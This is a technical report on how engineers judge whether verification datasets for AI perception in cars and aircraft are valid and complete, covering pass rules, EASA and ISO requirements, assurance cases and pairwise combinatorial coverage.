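# Validity and completeness of verification datasets for AI perception systems

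## What a verification dataset is, and why it cannot hold every input

A verification dataset is a collection of labelled sensor recordings, separate from the training data, on which engineers check an AI perception system against its requirements. Automated cars, trains and aircraft use perception systems to turn raw signals into a description of their surroundings, and an error such as overlooking a pedestrian can kill people. Engineers cannot test every input that a camera may deliver, so the evidence for safety comes from a finite sample. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the records in the sample are true and relevant (its validity) and on whether any relevant kind of situation is missing from it (its completeness). Engineers can provide evidence that a dataset is valid and complete, but they cannot fully prove either.

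### From sensor signals to an object list

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) divides an automated-driving system into perception, planning and control. As a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, its camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels many times a second. Its radar uses radio echoes to measure how far away objects are and how fast they approach or recede. Its lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in space. The perception function, usually a set of trained neural networks with some conventional code around them, finds objects in these signals, merges the results from the different sensors and tracks each object over time. It produces an object list, with entries such as "pedestrian, 18 metres ahead, 2 metres right of the lane, walking left at 1.4 metres per second". The planning software works from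 this list, not from the pixels, so the car will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

The verification dataset holds recorded sensor signals, which are the input to this chain, and a reference label for each recording, which gives the output the perception function should produce. Engineers run the signals through the function, compare the resulting object list with the labels, and count the missed pedestrians, false alarms and position errors.

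In machine learning terms, a verification dataset is a test set. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, follows the common division into three datasets. Training data establish the model's behaviour, validation data are used to tune settings such as the number of layers, and test data are used to assess the finished model independently. Despite its name, the validation set cannot count as independent evidence, because it has already shaped the model.

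### The number of possible inputs

A 1920 by 1080 colour frame has 2,073,600 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the frame has 6,220,800 values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible frames is therefore 256 to the power 6,220,800, which has about 15 million digits. For one second of video at 30 frames per second, the exponent is 30 times larger, and adding radar and lidar data multiplies the number of possible inputs again. A dataset of a billion frames would be very large, but a billion has only ten digits.

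Nearly all of these frames are coloured noise that no camera will ever record. The realistic ones are a tiny fraction, but nobody knows how to list or count them. The pedestrian at the crossing can stand one pixel further left, wear a different coat, push a pram or walk half hidden behind a van, and the asphalt can be wet or dry. Each change produces a new image.

However, a system can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be testable. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, yet engineers trust it after a modest number of tests.

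### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

The adding routine is testable because a written rule fixes the right answer for every input, and because a tester can see from the code which inputs the program treats alike. A ticket machine that charges the child fare below the age of 12 needs tests at 11, 12 and a few other ages. If it charges the right fare at 30, the tester can see from the code that it will also do so at 31.

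No one can specify, in terms of pixel values, what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers train a pedestrian detector instead of programming one. Kuwajima and colleagues call this limitation essential, because the model performs well by learning parameters that engineers could not have specified by hand. In their 2016 talk *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner observed that the training data then serve as the requirements, and asked how anyone would know that those data are complete.

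They added that human judgement of what is "almost the same" does not necessarily predict how a trained model will respond. Their slides reproduce pairs of pictures from earlier research in which a network recognised a car or a bus in one copy but not in the other, with the difference magnified to make it visible. Those networks are long obsolete and their successors are far more accurate, but a better average score does not establish that a result on one image holds for similar untested images. A correct detection in one frame at the crossing is weaker evidence about any other frame, even one that looks the same to a person.

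### What a held-out test set leaves open

Machine learning developers normally estimate how a model will do on new inputs by setting aside a random part of the collected data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part they held back. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that a random split gives the training and test data roughly the same distribution, but that how this distribution relates to the data met in operation remains unknown. Suppose a team films crossings in one city from May to September and holds back a fifth of the frames. Neither part contains snow, so a score of 99% on the held-out frames doesn't show how well the model will do at a snowy crossing in January.

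This problem is worse with video because consecutive frames are near copies. A random split will put one frame in the training data and its neighbour in the test set, so the score partly measures what the model has memorised. EASA accordingly treats two datasets as independent only if they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence.

An overall score can also hide failures on a small group. If 50 of the 100,000 pedestrians in a test set use a wheelchair and the detector misses all 50, its detection rate falls by 0.05 percentage points.

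Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a component that recognises stop signs and another that marks railway track in images. They measured both on existing public datasets, then enlarged the test data with inputs chosen to be difficult. Measured performance fell in both cases. A drop was to be expected, because their procedure favours new data that lower the score, and it does not show how often such inputs occur on roads or railways. It does show that the original test sets had left weaknesses undetected. Sahu and Carlan also note that the field has no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for such components.

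### Why formal proof does not remove the problem

For some programs, engineers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that covers all inputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, on a network from the carmaker Audi that computes the next waypoint directly from a camera image. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right.

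To prove a property of every image in which the road bends strongly to the right, a proof tool needs that set of images defined as constraints on the input variables. Cheng and colleagues judged it practically impossible to write such constraints for images. The easy alternative is to allow every possible pixel value, but then the tool always finds counterexamples that experts reject, because they have no texture and look too unlike anything a camera records.

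Their way round the obstacle has three parts:

- They trained a small additional classifier that recognises a right-hand bend from the values of neurons near the network's output.
- They recorded which values those neurons took on the training images (from −0.1 to 0.6, say, for one of them) and proved the property only for values inside the recorded limits.
- They proposed a monitor that raises a warning in operation whenever a value leaves those limits.

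On these terms they could prove that the Audi network never suggests steering far to the left in a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests driving straight on. The proof is conditional because the images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway and the small classifier may fail to flag a bend. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ at best. The proof therefore depends on a finite dataset and may not hold for inputs that the dataset fails to represent.

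Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. According to EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the closing report of a European research project on machine learning in aviation, most of the robustness and stability properties that current technology can verify are local, meaning they apply near particular inputs. Someone still has to choose those inputs and argue that they are sufficient.

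### Validity, completeness, coverage and representativeness

To claim that a dataset is missing nothing relevant, one must first state what is relevant. In automated driving, the usual starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to function. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses the definition from the engineering society SAE, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A crude ODD for the car at the crossing would be "city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and night, dry or in rain, no snow". EASA extends the idea to sensor parameters, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or blur from vibration.

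A dataset is valid if its inputs are realistic and come from the right sensors, its labels are correct, and its records are independent of the training data. It is complete if it contains every relevant kind of condition and every relevant combination of conditions. Coverage is a numerical measure of how much of a given list or space the dataset includes. A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it in the proportions expected in operation.

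De Gelder and colleagues adopt an earlier argument that a useful coverage measure must yield a percentage and that 100% must be achievable in practice. A percentage requires a known total, and there is no total number of kilometres to divide by, so distance driven is not a useful coverage measure.

An example shows how much the terms can differ. It uses an operating environment from Kuwajima and colleagues, with two kinds of weather and two times of day. The shares in the second column are also theirs, but the two datasets of 1,000 frames each are invented.

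| Condition at the crossing | Share in operation | Frames in dataset A | Frames in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 250 | 400 |
| Fine, night | 30% | 250 | 300 |
| Rain, day | 20% | 250 | 200 |
| Rain, night | 10% | 250 | 100 |

Both datasets contain all four combinations, so both have 100% coverage of this list, but only B is representative. Suppose the rainy-night frames in B are daytime pictures that a program has darkened and overlaid with streaks, without the glare of headlights on wet asphalt. B would still have full coverage and the correct mix, but its records for one of the four combinations would not be valid.

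A representative dataset can also be incomplete. If a child on a scooter appears in 0.05% of the frames encountered in operation, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 independent frames contains no such child is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%. According to EASA's research report, developers must increase the share of rare cases for the model to handle them correctly, but doing so makes the dataset less representative.

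Authors define these terms differently. In the glossary of EASA's guidance, a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD for the intended application, where the applicant's own data requirements specify what "sufficiently" means. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. They call data complete if they span the ODD combinatorially and representative if they follow the prescribed distribution, and they use ODD coverage as the umbrella term for both properties.

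De Gelder and colleagues define completeness differently, as the absence of missing values in the data. They use "coverage" for how much of the ODD a dataset represents. In their example, a recording lacks another road user's trajectory. The recording may still count towards every category on the list, so coverage can stay high even though important information is missing.

This report uses "completeness" in the aviation sense, meaning that a dataset contains every relevant kind and combination. Coverage is the number that measures progress towards completeness. A missing trajectory or label inside a record counts as a defect of validity. These definitions are a convention, but a reader who doesn't notice that the two literatures use the term differently can mistake a claim that the records are undamaged for a claim that the sample is broad.

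### Complete relative to what?

The datasets in the table cover all four combinations of the two conditions on the list. Adding a third condition, whether the pedestrian rides a scooter, raises the number of combinations to eight. If neither dataset contains a scooter, the coverage of both drops from 100% to 50%, although their frames are unchanged. The 100% figure was correct for the original list, but nobody could tell from it that the list was too short.

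Adding operating parameters to the list helps, but it also multiplies the combinations to check. One method that EASA suggests is to divide the input space into multidimensional boxes, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and count the data points in each box. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give ten billion boxes. For this reason, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls the evidence of completeness that EASA demands a significant engineering hurdle.

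Some features that matter in an image also have no parameter to divide. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify all possible backgrounds, and it relies on experts to review whether the ODD parameters are correct and complete. Their review can catch a missing parameter only if an expert thinks of it. According to the agency's research report, an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question, but engineers who knew that would already know what was missing.

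EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The Czech CAA's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025.

Even a flawless description of the ODD would leave a further gap, because a system can encounter conditions outside the ODD it was designed for. For example, snow can fall on a car whose ODD excludes snow. De Gelder and colleagues call the conditions a vehicle actually encounters the target operational domain, and argue that safe deployment depends on them. In 2024, they left the question of how much of that domain an ODD covers to future research. The method Stefani and colleagues published two years later takes the ODD as a given input.

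## Stating what the dataset must show

An ODD describes where a system has to work, but not how reliably. Engineers therefore need a written requirement that turns a safety goal for the whole car into something they can check on a dataset. They need it before they collect any recordings, partly because a bias can be very difficult to find in existing data, as Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of recommendations from rail, aviation and automotive companies. In their example, every cat sits indoors by a food bowl and every dog stands outdoors against a green background. A model trained on these pictures may learn to recognise bowls and grass instead of cats and dogs.

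### From a hazard to a pass rule

Suppose the car approaches the crossing at, say, 50 km/h, the object list omits a pedestrian, and the car hits them. Engineers have to decide how early the pedestrian must appear on the list and how often the perception function may fail.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If it needs half a second to confirm a detection and build up brake pressure, it travels 6.9 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 5 m/s² on wet asphalt takes another 13.9² / (2 × 5) = 19.3 metres, for a total of 26.2 metres. The engineers therefore require the pedestrian to be on the list by the time the car is 30 metres away. If the pedestrian is not on the list at that point, the approach counts as a miss. They count approaches rather than frames because the frames of one approach are nearly identical.

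The tolerable miss rate comes from a risk budget. Suppose the company accepts one collision from this cause in 10 million approaches to an occupied crossing. The engineers assume that the car's separate emergency brake will prevent 999 of every 1,000 collisions that a miss would otherwise cause. The perception function may then miss a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 approaches.

| Step | Requirement for the crossing |
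|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian because the object list omits them |
| Tolerable miss rate | 1 in 10,000 approaches to an occupied crossing |
| Range and conditions | On the list at 30 metres, at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, dry or in rain |
| Required records | Complete approaches, recorded with the production camera, radar and lidar, at crossings absent from the training data, with labels for position, light, weather and visibility of the pedestrian |
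| Pass rule | No miss in 30,000 independent approaches |

If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the function would have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a miss. The requirement for production sensors follows Cappi and colleagues, who recommend recording with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use in operation. They also recommend that developers identify any differences and estimate their effect, because a change in resolution or recording frequency, for example, can distort the data the model receives.

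The pass rule in the table is still ambiguous because the limit could apply to all approaches together or to each condition separately. In the operating environment used earlier, 10% of situations occur in rain at night, so a representative set of 30,000 approaches contains 3,000 of them. Passing all 3,000 supports a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000 on rainy nights, not 1 in 10,000. If the function really missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on those nights, these misses alone would reach the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. The engineers must therefore state how the limit applies. Applying it to each of the four conditions raises the number of approaches from 30,000 to 120,000.

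The emergency brake matters even more, because if it relies on the same camera, low sun may blind both systems and the assumed factor of 1,000 no longer holds. In the worst case, the perception function would have to meet the whole target of one in 10 million by itself, and the required dataset would be 1,000 times larger.

### The automotive standards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with harm caused by a system in which no component is broken. It calls this subject "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A circumstance such as low sun or dark clothing can be a triggering condition, which exposes a weakness in the design and leads to unsafe behaviour. The standard divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer's task is to reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios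 and to search for the unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

For a known triggering condition, the developer can write a direct requirement, such as a minimum number of approaches with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. Unknown scenarios cannot be specified in advance, so the developer has to sample widely in real traffic, or vary scenarios in simulation, and watch for failures that nobody predicted. If the car fails to recognise a person behind a large reflective umbrella, and engineers trace the failure to the umbrella, it becomes a known triggering condition and they can add a requirement for it. ISO 21448 leaves it to the developer to choose and justify the criterion for acceptable risk and the amount of testing that will support it.

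ISO/PAS 8800 is a more recent specification for AI in road vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset life cycle, which runs from requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. Each dataset requirement should be traceable to the AI safety requirement it serves and to the check that confirms it. If engineers extend the car's ODD to snow, they can then find the records and tests they need to change.

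Under the specification, verification means confirming with objective evidence that the specified requirements are met, while validation concerns the requirements for a particular intended use. At the crossing, verification would include counting the 30,000 approaches and checking that each has a label. Validation would include asking whether these approaches are good evidence about the streets where the car will drive. A dataset can pass verification and fail validation if the engineers wrote the wrong requirements.

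Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from which developers can derive dataset requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Their definition of completeness combines two meanings that other authors separate. Required fields must have values, and the dataset must cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data.

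They also recommend four established safety analysis methods for finding missing requirements. In a hazard and operability study, experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data. For the crossing, they might consider a dataset with no wheelchair users, less rain than the ODD requires or wrong pedestrian positions. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, to a cause in the dataset. Failure mode analysis starts with a defect in the data and traces its effects. System-theoretic analysis looks for unsafe interactions between parts of the system. The guidewords make the search more systematic, but the outcome depends on expert judgement. A fault tree also requires a hazard that someone has already identified.

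### The EASA objectives

For aviation, EASA has broken the same task into numbered objectives in its concept paper. The paper pairs them with "anticipated means of compliance", which describe how an applicant could satisfy the agency. Four parts of it deal most directly with completeness and representativeness:

- Under objective DA-04, the applicant writes down the quality requirements for all training, test and verification data. They cover the origin, relevance, annotation, accuracy and resolution of the data, protection against corruption, independence, completeness and representativeness.
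- Objective DM-07 requires checks throughout data management. For completeness, DM-07-1 calls for a review against the requirements and the ODD. DM-07-2 deals with representativeness, meaning that the samples are independent and follow the right distribution.
- Under DM-08, the applicant confirms at the end that the ODD was appropriate and that the test dataset covers all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
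- Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters.

The requirements under DA-04 also include timeliness, meaning confidence that the data will still apply when the system is in use. A set of crossing recordings from before electric scooters became common could fail this requirement. EASA expects stricter requirements for more critical functions. For a function of low criticality, it might accept some shared data between the training and test sets.

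For DM-07-1, EASA names several techniques but expects applicants to combine them case by case, usually with extensive expert work. For DM-07-2, it advises applicants to first set the requirements for selecting and verifying a technique, so that they don't try several statistical tests and keep the one that their dataset passes. EASA also warns that a test set may lose its value once engineers use its results to improve the data or the model, so the next version may need a new, independent test set.

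LM-16 sets the most specific coverage requirement, but it still leaves much to the applicant. Pairwise coverage would require rain at night, rain with a wheelchair user, and a wheelchair user at night, but not all three at once. The objective also does not specify how finely to divide a parameter or how many records each pair needs. A developer who divides light into "day" and "night" has fewer pairs to cover than one who adds dawn, dusk and low sun.

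These objectives come from Issue 02 of the concept paper and are guidance, not law. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03, which extends the paper to other AI techniques such as reinforcement learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period on the separate specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 closed in March. By 10 September, the agency had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal was still to come. EASA's September 2026 summary of the framework still lists controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness.

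### The EU AI Act and the UN rules

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. Developers must look for gaps in the data and consider the geographical and behavioural setting of the system's intended use. They must also check the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. EASA has listed this bias clause alongside its own objectives in a presentation. The article sets no percentage for "sufficiently representative" and no minimum number of records.

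An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for most provisions on high-risk systems from August 2026 or August 2027 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The 2028 date is for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law.

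Neither date makes Article 10 directly binding on the car at the crossing, because the Act exempts cars, aircraft and trains, which have their own approval systems, from most of its provisions. Instead, it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. Aviation is the furthest along in developing such rules. EASA describes its proposed specifications as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

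For automated cars, obligations come more directly from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum adopted a global framework on 24 June 2026. The framework consists of a Global Technical Regulation, listed as No. 26 in Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and a parallel UN Regulation for vehicle approval. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the expected date of entry into force. Countries that use the Global Technical Regulation must still bring it into their own law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

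As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these rules cover much more than a dataset test. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, carry out virtual, track and real-road tests, document a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. The safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The parallel regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs numbers 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some lighter categories.

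The overall standard is qualitative, requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a March 2026 session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes a draft without a single, bright-line performance metric. Individual clauses may still contain numbers, but neither account mentions a required pedestrian detection rate or dataset size.

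### How developers set their own thresholds

Some of these demands are absolute, such as EASA's rule that safety-related test data share no points with the training data. "All pairs" in LM-16 also means 100%, although the applicant decides which values count. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA asks for evidence of representativeness but sets no quantitative threshold. They propose bands, from "excellent" to "fail", for the mismatch between a dataset and its target distribution, and state that these are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

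Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed public datasets, simulators and data-checking tools and found four ways of setting pass marks. Users of benchmark datasets usually compare a model with a baseline or a leaderboard. Simulator users set a pass rule for each scenario, such as no collision. Researchers who study leakage between training and test data forbid any overlap, and tools that monitor data for changes let the user set the alarm level.

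A leaderboard position is a poor safety threshold because it depends on how well other detectors perform. If the best published detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and a new one misses one in 200, the new detector ranks first but still misses far more than the one in 10,000 allowed at the crossing. A threshold derived from a risk budget at least has a reason behind it, though someone must still set the budget by deciding how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined from a dataset.

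Dataset size is a separate problem. Cappi and colleagues recommend sufficient data for every operational situation, but concede that it is hard to determine exactly how much a given precision requires. The 30,000 approaches bound only one failure rate, and only if they are independent and representative.

### The assurance case

Since developers choose most thresholds themselves, they have to explain to a regulator or an independent assessor why their choices are good enough. An assurance case is a structured document that does this, and an assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. It has four elements, which for the crossing could be:

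- Claim: within the ODD, the perception function misses a pedestrian in at most one approach out of 10,000.
- Argument: the function passed on a dataset that represents such approaches and has correct labels, so the result also applies to approaches outside the dataset.
- Evidence: the test results, the coverage counts, the comparison with traffic data and an audit of the labels.
- Assumptions: the emergency brake prevents 999 of 1,000 collisions after a miss, and one approach in ten takes place on a rainy night.

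Writing the assumptions down lets others challenge the argument. If the company starts a service in a city where three approaches in ten take place on rainy nights, the test results stay the same but no longer support the claim. An assessor who sees only a score of 30,000 out of 30,000 cannot notice this. The method's weakness is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. A polished argument can rest on weak evidence, so assessors have to look for counterexamples, not just check that every claim has a document attached.

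In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building such cases. Developers work from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and must make an argument at each stage. The verification data should be independent of the team that develops the model.

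Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the crossing, relevant recordings are taken from the height and angle of a car's camera, not those of a camera on a lamp post. Complete data include the full range of weather, light and pedestrians in the ODD. Accurate data have correct labels, with boxes that enclose the whole pedestrian and little else. Balance concerns the number of examples of each feature, and developers need to justify having few examples of any feature.

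A balanced dataset is not necessarily representative. Of the two 1,000-frame datasets compared earlier, A is balanced and gives more information about rainy nights, while B is representative and gives a direct estimate of the overall miss rate. Cappi and colleagues want datasets to match the expected proportions when developers evaluate operational performance, though not necessarily during training. Developers who need both kinds of information can keep two test sets or adjust the results from a balanced set to reflect real frequencies.

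Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that they built as an open research example, and published the complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK uses radar to detect possible obstacles and a neural network to classify each one as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. Another component rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The developers wrote data requirements under each of the four AMLAS headings and linked them to the test results.

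They kept the problem manageable by choosing a very small ODD, with one pedestrian on a rural road in clear daytime weather and no other traffic, and by generating all the data in a simulator. Under those conditions, developers can list the relevant variations almost exhaustively and obtain exact labels. The case illustrates a full chain from hazard to evidence, but it does not support any claim about real roads.

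### Dataset requirements that a program can check

Abbaspour and colleagues work through dataset requirements in more detail. One requirement is that the training and validation datasets for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. They test this requirement on seven constructed cases. Sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 fully annotated images pass, while sets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail because they are too small. A set of 11,000 images also fails if only 9,500 are annotated.

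That last case would reveal a fault in the process, because 1,500 images have bypassed annotation. If nobody noticed, engineers could overestimate how much usable data they had. A program can run the check in seconds whenever the dataset changes, and the result is unambiguous.

The same rule would accept 11,000 annotated pictures of one dry crossing at noon but reject 9,000 that covered every condition in the ODD. In ISO/PAS 8800 terms, the check addresses only half of completeness, namely whether the required fields have values. Abbaspour and colleagues do ask reviewers to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they give no calculation for this number or for the 2,200 frames that another of their requirements sets as the minimum for a real-world test dataset.

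A third requirement concerns occlusion, the share of a pedestrian that other objects hide from view. Annotated pedestrians may be at most 70% hidden, and a sample at exactly 70% fails if someone determined its occlusion incorrectly. The limit may make sense for labelling, because people struggle to outline a barely visible pedestrian, but in a verification dataset it would exclude some of the most dangerous situations. Someone who steps out from behind a van is almost completely hidden at first, and a dataset could satisfy the limit without containing a single such case. A completeness requirement would need to set a minimum number of samples at each level of occlusion, including the highest that the car must handle.

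Their validation step goes beyond counting. Experts guess at possible failures, such as a network mistaking shadows for obstacles, and engineers simulate matching scenes and add them to the test data. Abbaspour and colleagues regard the results as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements under extreme conditions. This evidence covers only the failures the experts guessed, and it holds only to the extent that the simulated scenes resemble real ones.

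Published datasets rarely document coverage any better. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for explicit evidence of the nine properties in nine datasets, simulators, studies and tools. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used collections of driving recordings, had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. Their evidence of completeness and representativeness was only partial, because their published descriptions set no explicit targets for how much of an ODD the data should cover. Only a survey of datasets of rare and anomalous events had explicit evidence of completeness.

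## Listing the operating conditions and covering their combinations

To set an explicit target for how much of an ODD a dataset should cover, engineers have to turn the ODD into something they can count. They describe each recording in a few words, such as "night, rain, wet road, adult", rather than by its pixels. Experts choose which properties to describe, split each into a few values, and rule out combinations that cannot occur. This produces a finite table of conditions against which a program can check any dataset that carries the same descriptions.

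### From an ODD to a table of conditions

Experts usually start from an existing set of categories. PAS 1883, a specification from the British standards body BSI, sorts the attributes of an ODD into scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). A finer scheme has six layers: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and digital information. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which proposes a way of planning datasets for urban driving, adopts this scheme and adds the sensor configuration, because it determines which parts of the surroundings a recording can contain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the description of the conditions from recorded data, but this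 method cannot identify a condition that nobody recorded.

An expert can use a taxonomy as a checklist, for example to remember to consider roadworks at the crossing, but still has to decide whether the colour of a pedestrian's coat should be a separate dimension.

Engineers then split each dimension into values. Light is continuous, so they have to decide where "evening" ends and "night" begins. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage of the operational domain but leaves these boundaries to the standards of each field or, where none exist, to expert judgement. Ideally, the perception function would behave the same way on all recordings that share a value. Engineers cannot confirm this by reading a neural network's code, so they choose boundaries for physical reasons, such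 as the light level at which street lamps switch on.

Constraints then remove combinations that are physically impossible or lie outside the ODD. If experts remove a combination by mistake, it never appears as a gap in coverage. For example, a plausible rule that it cannot rain under a clear sky would delete sun showers, when low sun and wet asphalt together produce strong glare.

Carmakers have long used a related technique, the classification tree method, in which testers divide the input space into properties, list the possible values of each, and pick one value per property for each test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for tree-like structures. A wet road, for example, may result from rain, melting snow or a street-cleaning vehicle, so it doesn't belong under a single branch.

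### The Bosch table

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, worked through a complete example at Bosch. In their scenario, which they based on Euro NCAP's tests for protecting vulnerable road users, a child crosses an intersection against the rules in front of an approaching car. An expert described the scene with ten dimensions:

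| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Street condition | 5 | dry, wet, icy |
| Sky | 3 | cloudy, clear |
| Pose of the road user | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of road user | 2 | adult, child |
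| Contrast with the background | 2 | low, high |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2⁶ = 11,520 possible states. The Bosch team added one constraint, that a wet or icy street always reflects. This excludes half of the states for two of the five street conditions, which is a fifth of the total. Removing these 2,304 states leaves 9,216. The team concedes that the rule is only an illustration, since a wet street may not always reflect visibly.

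The table is small enough that a simulator could render all 9,216 images. But the same researchers needed 15 dimensions to describe just the roads and lanes where such scenes take place, which gave about 1.8 trillion states. Rendering them all at one image per second would take about 57,000 years.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing, a technique from conventional software engineering, reduces the task by requiring the dataset to contain every allowed combination of values for any t dimensions, rather than every complete state. To calculate t-way coverage, a program lists the allowed combinations of values for each group of t dimensions and counts how many appear in at least one record. It then adds up these counts over all groups and divides by the total number of allowed combinations. When t is 2, the measure is called pairwise coverage, which EASA's objective LM-16 specifies.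 When t equals the number of dimensions, full coverage again requires every allowed complete state.

The Bosch table has 27 values, which give 27² = 729 ordered pairs, but 83 of these take both values from the same dimension (4² + 5² + 3² + 3² + 6 × 2²). Subtracting these and halving the rest, because order does not matter, gives (729 − 83) / 2 = 323 pairs. The constraint rules out two, a wet street without reflection and an icy street without reflection, so 321 remain.

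Each record contains one value for each of the ten dimensions and therefore covers 45 pairs at once. This is why a small set can be enough. It needs at least 20 records, because time of day and street condition alone have 4 × 5 = 20 combinations and a record can contain only one of them. PICT, an open-source program, found a set of 21 that covers all 321 pairs. Larger values of t quickly become more expensive:

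| t | Combinations to cover | Records PICT needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

At t = 8 the set is already almost half the size of the full list of 9,216 states.

Gladisch and colleagues also tested whether random selection would do as well. They drew sets of 21, 30, 50 and 100 states, 100 times for each size. The sets of 21 missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and the sets of 50 still missed about 3.2. The sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. The last few pairs take longest to cover because they belong to the dimensions with the most values. If every value is equally likely, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of including an icy street at night, so the chance that 50 draws all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

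These draws overstate how well random collection covers the combinations, because they give an icy street the same chance as a dry one. A car recording ordinary traffic in most cities will meet ice far less often. NIST, the US standards agency, developed much of this technique for software. Its *Autonomous Systems* argues that combinatorial methods efficiently test rare combinations that other methods would probably leave out.

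### Auditing datasets that already exist

Most companies already own recordings. The Bosch researchers had eight scenarios from earlier simulations, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. PICT can start from existing scenarios, and it generated 15 more to cover the remaining pairs. The total of 23 was only two more than in a set designed from scratch.

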